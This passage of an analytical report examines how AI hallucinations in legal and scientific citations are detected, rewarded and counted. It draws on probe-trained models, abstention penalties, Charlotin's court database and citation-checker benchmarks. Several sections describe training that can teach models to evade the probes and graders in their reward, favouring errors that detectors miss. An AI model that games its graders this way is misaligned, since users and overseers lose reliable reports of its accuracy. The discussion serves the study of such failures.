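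| Per 100 hallucinations by the original model | Number |
|---|---|
| Still produced by the trained model, with corrections inserted | 55 |
| Missed by the probes | 24 |
| Flagged but mishandled | 13 |
| Flagged and properly corrected or retracted | 18 |
| Left at the end | 42 |

The missed and mishandled errors add up to 37, five fewer than the 42 left at the end, presumably because some attempted corrections added new errors. Of those 42, 24 (57%) are errors that the probes never flagged. That share is higher than the 44% the probes missed because correcting flagged errors shrinks the total but leaves the missed errors in it. If the probes also missed 44% of the original model's errors, the number of missed errors fell from 44 to 24, so the training reduced the errors the probes miss as well as those they flag.

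### Why the probes kept working

After training, the probes that scored the corrections worked as well on the new model as on the old one. Goodfire attributes this largely to running the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so that training could not change the internal activity they read. That probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave's detector, which they used only to label data, also read the original model.

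The rewards differed more. Goodfire rewarded Gemma only for dealing with claims the probes had already flagged, so an unflagged false claim earned nothing, and the reward did not favor hidden errors over visible ones. In the FAR.AI experiments, a hidden error earned the highest reward available. Goodfire's training also lasted only about 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might teach a model to fool the probes. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, other researchers have seen models evade a deception probe that fed directly into the reward, though a strong enough KL penalty prevented this.

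The bigger doubt is that the 58% may leave out some hallucinations, because Gemini both supplied the labels that trained the probes and counted the hallucinations at the end. If Gemini labeled a false claim as correct, the probes learned to accept similar claims, and the final count missed them too. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that using Gemini for both makes their labels mostly consistent by construction, and they checked samples by hand.

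This blind spot could hide some citation errors. One of Gemma's answers cited a 2003 study by "Tramontano et al." that does not exist, which a web search is a good way to discover. To catch a real study cited for something it doesn't say, Gemini would have to find the full text and read the relevant part. Training could therefore have replaced some fabricated citations with misgrounded ones without affecting the 58%. The results don't indicate that this happened, but they couldn't have revealed it if it had.

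### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

All these detectors leave open what a model should say when it has no good answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of testing models encourages them to bluff. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, looked at ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

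Their remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an admission of ignorance 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a model answer only when it is more than 75% sure, the penalty has to be 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 by mistake.) A model that is 60% sure of a case would then expect to lose 0.6 points by citing it. With no penalty, it would expect to gain 0.6.

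The researchers also want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. In the version that *Nature* published, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they tested a simple fix on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained when its two answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the fix, but it can score better under a rule that gives credit for abstaining.

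Unlike that experiment, others did train models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. Encouraging models to abstain too much too early can backfire. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which a model that still gets most questions wrong learns to decline them before discovering that it could answer some correctly.

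More flexible rewards have had modest success so far. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjusted the reward for abstaining as training went on. Their method beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets and kept accuracy the same. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty gives a single trade-off between answering more questions and getting fewer wrong. Its method trains one model to follow whatever confidence target it receives. This would suit legal work, where a lawyer collecting leads can tolerate more bad suggestions than one about to file a brief.

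### When the grader misses errors

The arithmetic above assumes that the grader recognizes every wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues note that several popular tests use language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a bluff as correct. If the grader accepts a share *a* of wrong answers, each wrong answer earns on average

*a* − (1 − *a*) × *L*

instead of −*L*. The next table uses a penalty of 3 and the invented approval rates from the earlier example.

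| Wrong answers that the grader accepts | The model gains by answering if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 5%, as for fabricated citations | 74% |
| 60%, as for misgrounded citations | 38% |
| 75% or more | 0% |

The penalty almost eliminates risky guesses about whether a case exists, but it would still reward guesses about what a real case says, even when they are fairly unlikely to be right. The developer intended a threshold of 75% for both kinds of guess.

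A larger penalty can make up for a weak grader, up to a point. When no supporting case exists, a misgrounded citation scores more on average than admitting that there is none only if the penalty is below *a*/(1 − *a*). With a grader that accepts 60% of misgrounded citations, that threshold is 1.5 points, so a penalty of 3 is enough but a penalty of 1 isn't. If the grader accepts 90%, the penalty has to exceed 9. A penalty that large would also discourage the model from citing a sound case unless it was very sure of it, at least for the kinds of error that the grader catches more reliably.

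Penalties also depend on the model having some signal of when it might be wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studied hallucinations that models produce with high certainty on questions they can answer correctly. Methods that filter out uncertain answers let many of these through, whichever measure of certainty the researchers used. Stricter thresholds would catch more of them but also throw out correct answers given with less certainty.

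### The errors that survive an invitation to admit ignorance

If models do learn to admit ignorance, the errors left over should be mostly confident ones. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, published in October, tested whether these are harder to deal with. They sorted wrong answers by asking each question in up to 30 different wordings and with several different instructions:

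- Semantic illusion: at least one version of the question gets the right answer, so the model has the knowledge but didn't use it the first time.
- Expressed uncertainty: no version gets the right answer, but the model admits doubt at least once. Kim and colleagues don't count this as hallucination.
- Confabulation: the model is wrong and sounds sure of itself every time.

A confabulation in this sense differs from a fabricated citation. A model could be just as persistently wrong about what a real case decided.

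The researchers ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two fairly small models, using trivia and other factual questions. They sorted the errors twice, the second time with an added instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table gives the average results for the seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
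|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by detectors | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Corrected once detected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Share of wrong answers, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected once detected | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

Confabulations were much harder to correct than semantic illusions in both cases. They were also somewhat harder to detect across all 14 methods. For these seven methods, however, the difference in detection appears only with the invitation, when the miss rate for confabulations rises from about 34% to 50%.

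That jump is a composition effect, with no sign that encouraging honesty made the remaining errors harder to detect. The detectors saw only the original questions both times. The invitation changed how the researchers sorted the errors, by moving most confabulations into the group for expressed uncertainty. The few that stayed were already the hardest to detect. Weighted by each group's share, the average miss rate is about 33% with the invitation, almost the same as without it.

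The counts look much better than the rates. If a product gave its model the same invitation and got the same split, confabulations would fall from 36 to 4 per 100 wrong answers, and undetected confabulations would fall from about 12 to 2. These estimates are rough because the individual methods varied greatly. The number of semantic illusions would barely change, and they are the larger group, so most of the confident errors that detectors missed would be ones the model could have avoided.

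Two other results are relevant to legal products. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%, which gives some support for retrieval. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that used a model's internal activity detected confabulations best and those that relied on its wording did worst, so Goodfire's choice of probes makes sense.

### When suppression corrects and when it selects

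A detector's average catch rate can mislead. Under Cundy and Gleave's scores, a lie has a higher expected reward than the truth if its own chance of being caught is below one third, however well the detector does on other lies. If a model can find such lies, training will reward it for telling them, and so will select for errors the detector misses instead of correcting the model.

A citation lookup is an extreme case because it catches no misgrounded citations. If it replaced the lie detector and the scores stayed the same, every misgrounded citation would earn 2 points, more than any honest answer could, even if a sound case were available. Adding cases to the database or catching more fabrications would not help. The developer would have to add a grader that reads court opinions, or stop rewarding citations that merely look good more than correct ones.

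The same lookup should do little harm when hidden errors get no more reward than honest answers. Goodfire's training came close to meeting this condition, and the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose would meet it with a good enough grader. The model must also be able to give an honest answer, either a sound case or an admission of ignorance that scores higher than a plausible substitute. Little exploration and a strong KL penalty make training less likely to find the hidden errors, but those errors would still get more reward than honest answers, so longer or more aggressive training could undo the protection.

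None of these experiments was designed to count fabricated and misgrounded citations separately. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same legal questions, with a citation lookup in the reward for only one. People who had read the cited opinions would then count each copy's misgrounded citations. Neither these people nor any automatic checker used in their place could be involved in the training, because otherwise the count would miss the same errors that went unpenalized in training.

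## 2023 to 2026: how often each kind of error appears

Until someone runs such a test, the historical record is the nearest substitute. If fixes displace errors, misgrounded citations should have become more common since 2023 as fabricated ones became rarer. Showing this would require counts of both kinds, made the same way each year, but the large counts published in 2026 either cover only fabricated citations or include misgrounded ones only when a court noticed them.

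### Eight ChatGPT models and the same 92 prompts

Besides testing citation checkers, Liu and colleagues measured how often successive ChatGPT models invent cases. They collected court filings that contained AI-generated false citations and reconstructed prompts that could have produced those filings. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, which came out in late 2025. One prompt describes a woman who can't afford court fees and asks for an objection, citing relevant cases, to a judge's recommendation that she pay them. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, about eleven per document, and the researchers checked them all against CourtListener and Westlaw.

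Around 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fabricated or had mismatched names. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, and chance is very unlikely to explain the rise (p = 0.001). For documents with eleven citations, those rates mean nearly three false citations per document from GPT-3.5, about one for every seven documents from GPT-4o, and about three for every four documents from GPT-5.1. So even the most visible kind of error has not declined steadily, although people who worry that errors are shifting toward undetectable kinds usually assume it has.

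These rates don't describe AI drafting in general. The prompts came from filings that already contained errors, so they are probably harder than average. All eight models were defaults for free ChatGPT users, and in their summary Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to free and low-cost models. A paid model or a legal product with a citation filter might do much better. The experiment also stops at GPT-5.1, so it doesn't cover the models that people used for most of 2026.

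Newer models cite more cases per document, and the cases they cite are less famous. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from elsewhere, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. The GPT-4o family cited the least famous cases but also had the lowest rate of invention, so obscurity alone can't explain GPT-5.1's higher rate.

Misuse of an obscure case is harder to notice. A judge may remember what a landmark case decided and spot a misstatement without looking anything up, but has to read the opinion when the case is unfamiliar. If models cite more obscure cases, reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of misgrounded citations, even if they are as careful as before and the models misuse cases no more often.

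### Where 24 citations in every hundred went

The share of citations that were real rose by about 24 percentage points from GPT-3.5 to the mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the real cases supported the text, so we can't tell from their experiment whether misgrounded citations rose or fell.

Suppose that every model misuses 20% of the real cases it cites (an invented figure), and that reviewers catch 95% of false citations and 40% of misgrounded ones, as in the opening example.

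| Per 100 citations | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o, mid-2024 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or mismatched (measured) | 25 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Misgrounded (assumed: 20% of the rest) | 15 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
| All errors | 40 | 21 | 25.3 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 10.3 | 11.9 | 11.5 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the number of errors almost halves, but the number that reviewers miss goes up. More of GPT-4o's citations are to real cases, so it has more opportunities to misuse one, and missed errors can increase this way even if the model isn't evading detection.

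The rise in errors that reviewers miss would also disappear if GPT-4o misused 17% of the real cases it cited instead of 20%. An improvement of that size seems plausible, because a model that has learned more real cases should also have learned more about their rulings, but these results don't show whether it happened. Someone with legal training could find out by reading a few hundred of the real cases each model cited and comparing them with what the model wrote.

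### Nonexistent references in scientific papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) measured errors in finished scientific papers, which test prompts can't do. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections, including the preprint server bioRxiv and the medical archive PubMed Central. Nonexistent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and Yin conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone. They were especially common in fields that took up AI quickly, in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance, and in papers by small teams of early-career authors.

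This audit has a large advantage over court records, because Yin could count references that nobody had complained about. But it covers only references that don't exist. Like the ChatGPT experiment, it leaves out real papers cited for findings they don't contain.

Searching for the title would expose most invented papers, but people don't always do it, and preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers catch only 20% of nonexistent references and 10% of misused ones. A filter that removes nonexistent references would then prevent many unnoticed errors. To cancel the benefit, the AI system would have to replace almost nine in ten of the removed references with misused ones.

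An error can become rarer per citation but more common overall, which may also help explain the rise in 2025. GPT-4o invented far fewer cases than GPT-3.5, but the total can still grow if many more people draft with AI.

### Charlotin's database of court decisions

The main record of AI hallucinations in court is a database that Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on them. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 involved licensed lawyers and most of the others involved people representing themselves.

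Charlotin's database covers cases in which a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough, though he makes some exceptions. He finds decisions through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best for the United States. In early June 2026, according to UNC Law Library, the database held 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put a warning about unverifiable citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. The gap was widest for state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 cases and Westlaw 152.

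In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin records whether each decision involved a fabrication, a false quotation or a misrepresentation of the law. All three kinds of error appeared from the start. His entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations, although the case is famous only for the fabrications.

In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem now often appears as "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases", which it contrasted with fake cases that are easier to recognise. A breakdown of Charlotin's database by error type and year would be the obvious way to check for this shift, but published summaries mostly give totals. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) ranks fabricated citations first, ahead of misrepresented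 precedents and false quotations, but gives no counts.

### Fifty decisions from May 2026

The following counts give a rough idea of how often each kind of error appears in a small part of the database. They use the codes Charlotin had given to the fifty newest decisions as of 30 May 2026, all dated between 19 and 29 May. A decision can appear in more than one row.

| Problem recorded | Decisions | Of these, decisions with no fabrication |
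|---|---|---|
| Something fabricated | 42 | – |
| A case or rule misrepresented | 28 | 2 |
| False quotation | 14 | 5 |
| No type recorded | 2 | – |

Fabrications still appeared in 42 of the 48 decisions with a recorded error type. The Fifth Circuit was right that misuse of real cases is common, but at least in these two weeks it mostly appeared alongside fake cases rather than replacing them.

Of the 28 decisions that recorded a misrepresentation, 26 also recorded a fabrication. Only one of the fifty, *Butler v. Fidelity*, rested on misrepresentation alone. False quotations appeared without a fabrication more often, in five of the fourteen decisions that recorded them. This pattern would be expected if detection depends on effort, because false quotations are easier to check than misrepresentations.

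Misrepresentations and fabrications may occur together so often because someone who files a brief without reading the cases will probably leave both kinds of error in it. Or a fake case may lead the court to examine everything else, as happened in *Whiting*, while briefs that only misuse real cases go through without comment. The codes can't separate these explanations, and fifty decisions are too few to support precise percentages. But if the second explanation is even partly right, court records will badly distort the picture of any shift from fabrication to misrepresentation.

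### How a record of noticed errors can mislead

Suppose 100 briefs misuse a real case, and 50 of them also cite a fake one. Courts look closely at 60% of the briefs with a fake case and 5% of the rest, so they record misuse in about 33 briefs. Then the AI tools improve, and only 5 of the 100 briefs cite a fake case. If courts look closely at each kind of brief at the same rates as before, they now record misuse in about 8.

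All 100 briefs still misuse a case, but recorded misuse has fallen by three-quarters. Among the briefs in which courts record misuse, the share with no fake case has risen from 8% to 61%. These changes would be a composition effect with no displacement, although a judge who read the decisions would reasonably conclude that errors were becoming rarer and subtler.

Deciding whether AI was responsible adds another bias. Invented cases were very rare before language models, so a court that finds one can fairly suspect AI. But lawyers have always overstated and misquoted real cases. One brief written before ChatGPT, which Liu and colleagues used in their tests, misquoted a court's phrase "jurisdiction of all" as "jurisdiction over all". A court that finds that a brief has overstated a precedent may simply reject the argument without mentioning AI, and then the decision won't qualify for the database.

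Courts have even less reason to write about some AI errors, because a brief can contain them even if all its citations are sound. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings.

Lawyers can also remove the visible part of an error themselves. According to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, a federal court in Oregon found in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* that deleting fake cases from a brief while keeping the statements of law attributed to them did not correct it, and called the deletion a coverup. A reader who saw only the edited brief would have no false citation to find, as with the answers in which Westlaw's tool stated overruled rules without a citation.

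Other changes have the opposite effect, making misrepresentations more likely to be recorded. Courts that have seen many of these briefs may read cited cases more suspiciously than in 2023. In late May 2026, UNC Law Library reports, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and "are accurately cited". This gives opponents a reason to object to misused cases as well as invented ones. If recorded misrepresentations increase in Florida, the rule may explain more of the increase than any change in the models.

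### The fall in 2026

The database grew very fast at first. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The quarterly numbers then fell. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to the time of writing. Charlotin attributes the drop largely to better AI models and tools.

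He may be right, but some of the drop is probably because decisions take time to find. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for all earlier years. In late December 2025 the database held only about 712, so Charlotin must have added some 230 older decisions during 2026, which raised the count for those years by about a third. He is still adding older decisions. The total was 2,184 on 10 October, according to Vaquill AI, and by late November it had risen by 150, more than the 117 cases from the whole of the current quarter.

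The third quarter would need about 23% more cases to match the first quarter's current count. If late additions are as large as they were earlier, they would more than close that gap, though the first quarter will gain some cases too. The decline could be real but smaller than it looks. Even with the drop, 2026 already has more cases than all previous years combined.

A real decline would also be weak evidence about displacement, because the database can't be used to link errors to fixes such as citation filters. About 60% of the American entries involve people without lawyers, who are unlikely to subscribe to a legal product with such a filter. Vaquill AI reviewed 587 American entries involving lawyers and found the AI tool marked "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466. Only 117 identified a tool, which was ChatGPT or a GPT model in about 57 and a product sold to lawyers in roughly 30 to 40.

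Comparing those 30 to 40 entries with the ChatGPT ones would help test whether legal products remove fake cases but leave misused ones. If they do, their entries should contain fewer fabrications and relatively more misrepresentations. Two of the fifty decisions from May name Fastcase, a legal research service, and they don't fit that pattern because both involve fabricated cases. But two decisions are weak evidence, and one of those filers had also used Google's AI.

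Lexis plans to explain what is wrong with each suspected citation in a decision, according to UNC Law Library, distinguishing invented cases, invented names attached to real citations, invented quotations and invented holdings. Researchers could then count individual errors by type and date, but only those that a court had written about. To find errors that nobody noticed, they would have to pick filings at random, including unchallenged ones, and read the cases cited in them.

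## 2026: what automatic citation checks catch and what they let through

Nobody can count the errors that courts failed to notice, but researchers can plant errors in sound documents and count how many a checker misses. These tests measure the checker's catch rate, which is *f* in the opening formula, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of sound citations it wrongly flags. Because the researchers choose how many errors of each kind to plant, the tests can show which errors get past a checker, but not whether the checker would lead a drafting model to make different errors.

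### Three ways to spoil a sound citation

Verma took roughly 2,000 citations from American court opinions and several hundred from briefs, and altered them at three levels of difficulty. The easiest replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document. The next used another case cited nearby in the same opinion. The hardest kept the case and changed only the pinpoint citation.

Each model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation had no pinpoint. It had to answer whether the source supported the statement and explain why. No model had to search for anything, so gaps in a database can't explain the misses. These are the results for court opinions:

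| | Unrelated case caught | Nearby case caught | Wrong pinpoint caught | Sound citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| Range for all fourteen configurations | 95–100% | 74–93% | 37–61% | 4–44% |

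In briefs, the models caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases and 52–83% of the wrong pinpoints. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page stand out more, but didn't test this.

The nearby cases most closely resemble the misgrounded citations in the earlier examples, where a model cites a real case on a related subject. Most of the models caught more than four in five of the nearby cases.

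A model's general ability did not reliably predict its catch rate. Claude Opus 4.6, nominally the strongest of the three Anthropic models, caught the fewest wrong pinpoints of all fourteen configurations. It also raised the fewest false alarms, while GPT-4o caught the most wrong pinpoints but flagged one in three sound citations. Much of the difference comes from how readily a model flags anything. Reasoning before answering was a clearer improvement, since it raised GPT-5.4's catch rate for wrong pinpoints in opinions from 48.5% to 59.8% while false alarms fell slightly.

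### Why a wrong page passes

One test passage quotes the rule that a company's statements "must be analyzed in context" from a 1993 decision about bonds for a Trump casino. The supporting text is on page 364, but Verma changed the cited page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its explanation quoted a sentence about context that doesn't appear on page 371.

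Two pages of the same opinion usually concern the same dispute and often the same statute. The models tended to count this shared topic as support, whether or not the page made the specific point. In about two-thirds of the wrong pinpoints that GPT-5 missed, its explanation cited an express statement that was not on the page. A lawyer reading that explanation would have little reason to open the case.

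Many of these misses were avoidable without legal judgment. When the passage quoted the cited case and GPT-5 missed the wrong pinpoint, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A text search could have flagged most of those errors, but it would also flag sound quotations that a lawyer had shortened or adjusted.

Verma then used a stricter prompt, instructing the models to look for quoted words on the page, to separate a shared topic from support, and to say that a page "expressly states" something only if it does. The catch rate for wrong pinpoints in opinions rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. False alarms rose too, by 1 to 25 points across opinions and briefs. GPT-5 also improved by 10.5 points on passages without quotations, so matching quotations doesn't explain the whole gain.

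### Two hundred errors through one filter

Suppose a set of court opinions contains 100 citations to unrelated cases, 100 wrong pinpoints and 800 sound citations. A product runs every citation through one of these models and deletes those the model flags. The mix of citations is invented, but the rates are measured.

| | Unrelated cases left | Wrong pinpoints left | Sound citations deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
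| No filter | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.2 | 40.2 | 105 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, stricter prompt | 0.1 | 26.8 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8 | 63.5 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 0.4 | 48.5 | 41 |

With GPT-5.4 and the ordinary prompt, about 40 errors remain after filtering. Wrong pinpoints make up more than 99% of them, up from half before. Their share rose because the filter removed nearly all the other errors. The filter only deletes citations, so it did not displace errors into wrong pinpoints, whose number fell from 100 to 40. Someone who saw only the filtered documents could easily and wrongly conclude that AI had switched from crude mistakes to subtle ones.

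This filter also helps much more than the lookup in the opening example, which removed only fabricated citations and reduced unnoticed errors from 39 to 36. If reviewers again catch 95% of the easy errors and 40% of the hard ones, they miss 65 errors without this filter and about 24 with it. A filter that reads the source can reduce the errors people overlook, even if it works less well on them than on obvious errors.

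The surviving errors are probably also less harmful than average. Each wrong pinpoint began as a sound citation, so the case usually supports the statement, but on another page. That wastes a reader's time, but it is a smaller problem than citing a case for the opposite of what it decided.

False alarms are the main drawback. The stricter prompt makes GPT-5.4 catch about 13 more errors but delete 51 more sound citations, nearly four for each extra error caught. With Claude Opus 4.6, it catches about 15 more errors for only 8 more false alarms, although Opus still misses more errors overall. False alarms look like a bigger problem when errors are rare. In an opinion with 99 sound citations and one wrong pinpoint, GPT-5.4 with the ordinary prompt would flag about 13 sound citations and have a 60% chance of catching the bad one.

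Two design choices that Verma did not test could undo part of the benefit. Having the drafting model replace each flagged citation until one passes could cause displacement by favoring wrong citations that the checker tends to accept. Showing users the checker's explanations could mislead them. If GPT-5.4's explanations contain made-up support as often as GPT-5's did, about 27 of the 40 remaining errors would come with a false statement that the page supports them.

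### Agents that have to find the opinion

In practice, a citation checker is seldom given the right page. Liu and colleagues' benchmark requires an agent to find the court opinions itself. Of its 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in half of those. The other 300 are one-sentence statements of what a case decided, which language models wrote for an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues. The test set has 390 excerpts.

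GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% when it couldn't search. But only 40.8% of the agent's flags were correct, so about three of every five were wrong. Because of this low precision, its F1 score, which combines precision with the catch rate, was only 55.0%.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, had the best F1 score, 68.8%, with a precision of 76.1%. But it caught only 62.8% of the errors and missed more than twice as many as GPT-5, a difference that someone choosing a checker by F1 alone would not see.

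| Share of errors caught | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pinpoint | 52.8% | 3.6% |

By these percentages, GPT-5 missed 49 of 314 errors: 25 wrong pinpoints, 22 misstated holdings and 2 altered quotations. This is the same composition effect as in the filter calculation, except that nearly half of the errors it missed misstate the law.

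Even so, the 83.2% detection rate for misstated holdings is good evidence that a checker can find many subtle errors once it opens the source. GPT-5 spent over a third of its actions searching or reading opinions it had already retrieved. The weakest model, Qwen3-8B, instead spent about half of its actions on citation lookups, and it caught 45.8% of the misstated holdings.

The figure may be somewhat inflated. Liu and colleagues checked the 300 one-sentence statements by hand and found only 42 correct. The other 258 appear to make up more than half of the benchmark's 416 misstated holdings. An agent could catch all 258 by flagging every one-sentence statement, so a high catch rate on them doesn't prove careful reading. Separate catch rates for the statements and the briefs would show how much this affects the figure.

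Many of the misses also had little to do with how subtle the errors were. Liu and colleagues attribute over a third of the misses they reviewed to the step limit and another 30.6% to unreliable behavior, such as stopping early or returning output in the wrong format. Together, those shares would come to about 33 of the 49 misses, so fixing both problems could plausibly recover many of them. In about 40% of excerpts, the agent wasted steps by looking up the same citation more than once.

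Wrong pinpoints are harder to check because free copies of opinions often lack page numbers. In Verma's test, GPT-5 caught 77% of wrong pinpoints in briefs when it had the page, compared with 52.8% here. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 74.8% and 18.9%. The two tests used different briefs and changed the page numbers differently, so the gaps are only a rough guide to how much the catch rate falls without the page.

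Checkers also raise false alarms when an opinion is missing from a database. The test set includes 132 sound citations that a CourtListener lookup can't find, mostly because they use Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of them elsewhere, for example by finding a federal court document that cited the same decision. A checker that treats "not found" as "invented" will wrongly flag lawyers' citations to obscure cases, and newer models cite such cases more often.

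### Errors that get harder to find with each rewrite

A check may also come too late. Some products pass work through several models, with one gathering facts, another analyzing them and a third writing the report. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong numbers in material drawn from company filings and tracked them through four stages. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, served in turn as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer.

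In one illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems. The reviewer has no source documents and approves the report because it is consistent.

Singh and Pawar ran two checks on the output of every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the right answers, and a simple program compared the numbers with the source material.

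| Errors caught after each stage | Researcher | Analyst | Writer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 60.4% | 53.2% | 50.9% |
| Number comparison | 91.9% | 73.1% | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| At least one of the two | 97.7% | 84.4% | 76.3% | 76.3% |

Almost all of the decline happened while the analyst and the writer were turning plain figures into calculations and prose. Errors can become less detectable this way without increasing in number. This differs from displacement as defined here because no filter had suppressed anything.

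Some of the errors that neither check found may have dropped out of the text. In a later experiment with a different model in the four roles and no checking, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report. The decline in the table could therefore make the remaining errors look better hidden than they were.

In that later experiment, checking after every handoff left 16.2% of the errors in the final report, while a single check at the end left 58.4%. Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the choice of checking tool. But their final check could only flag errors, while the earlier ones passed corrections to the next model, so the comparison was bound to favor checking early. The falling catch rates in the table are better evidence for checking early.

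Singh and Pawar expect the same pattern in legal work but tested only financial reports. A case citation might survive rewriting better than a number because readers can use it to look up the case. But the citation helps only if later models keep it attached to the claim it originally supported.

### Errors that a model repeats

Another kind of check needs no source. It asks a model the same question several times and treats answers that change as unreliable. This catches guesses, but it misses wrong answers that the model gives every time. One model answered baseball three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but the right answer was football.

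*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) separated repeated errors from varying ones in four small open models' answers to factual questions. It measured detection by AUC, the chance that a check rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Checking for disagreement scored 0.80 to 0.96 on varying errors but 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated ones.

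The researchers acknowledge that part of that gap exists by definition, since they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. When they instead measured differences in the wording or meaning of the full answers, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but still appeared in all twelve combinations of model and question set.

Repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of all errors, depending on the model and the questions, or 7% to 56% under a stricter rule for when two answers count as the same. They were harder to detect, but not impossible. For two of the models, a detector that followed how a single answer took shape, without comparing it with other answers, scored 0.60 to 0.79 on them.

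A consistency check used as a filter would therefore remove mostly varying errors and leave the repeated ones, which is another composition effect. Increasing model size may shift the mix in the same direction. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Varying errors fell markedly as the models grew, while repeated errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Some of the larger models' repeated errors may be on questions that a smaller model answered wrongly in several different ways, but the overall trend doesn't show how many.

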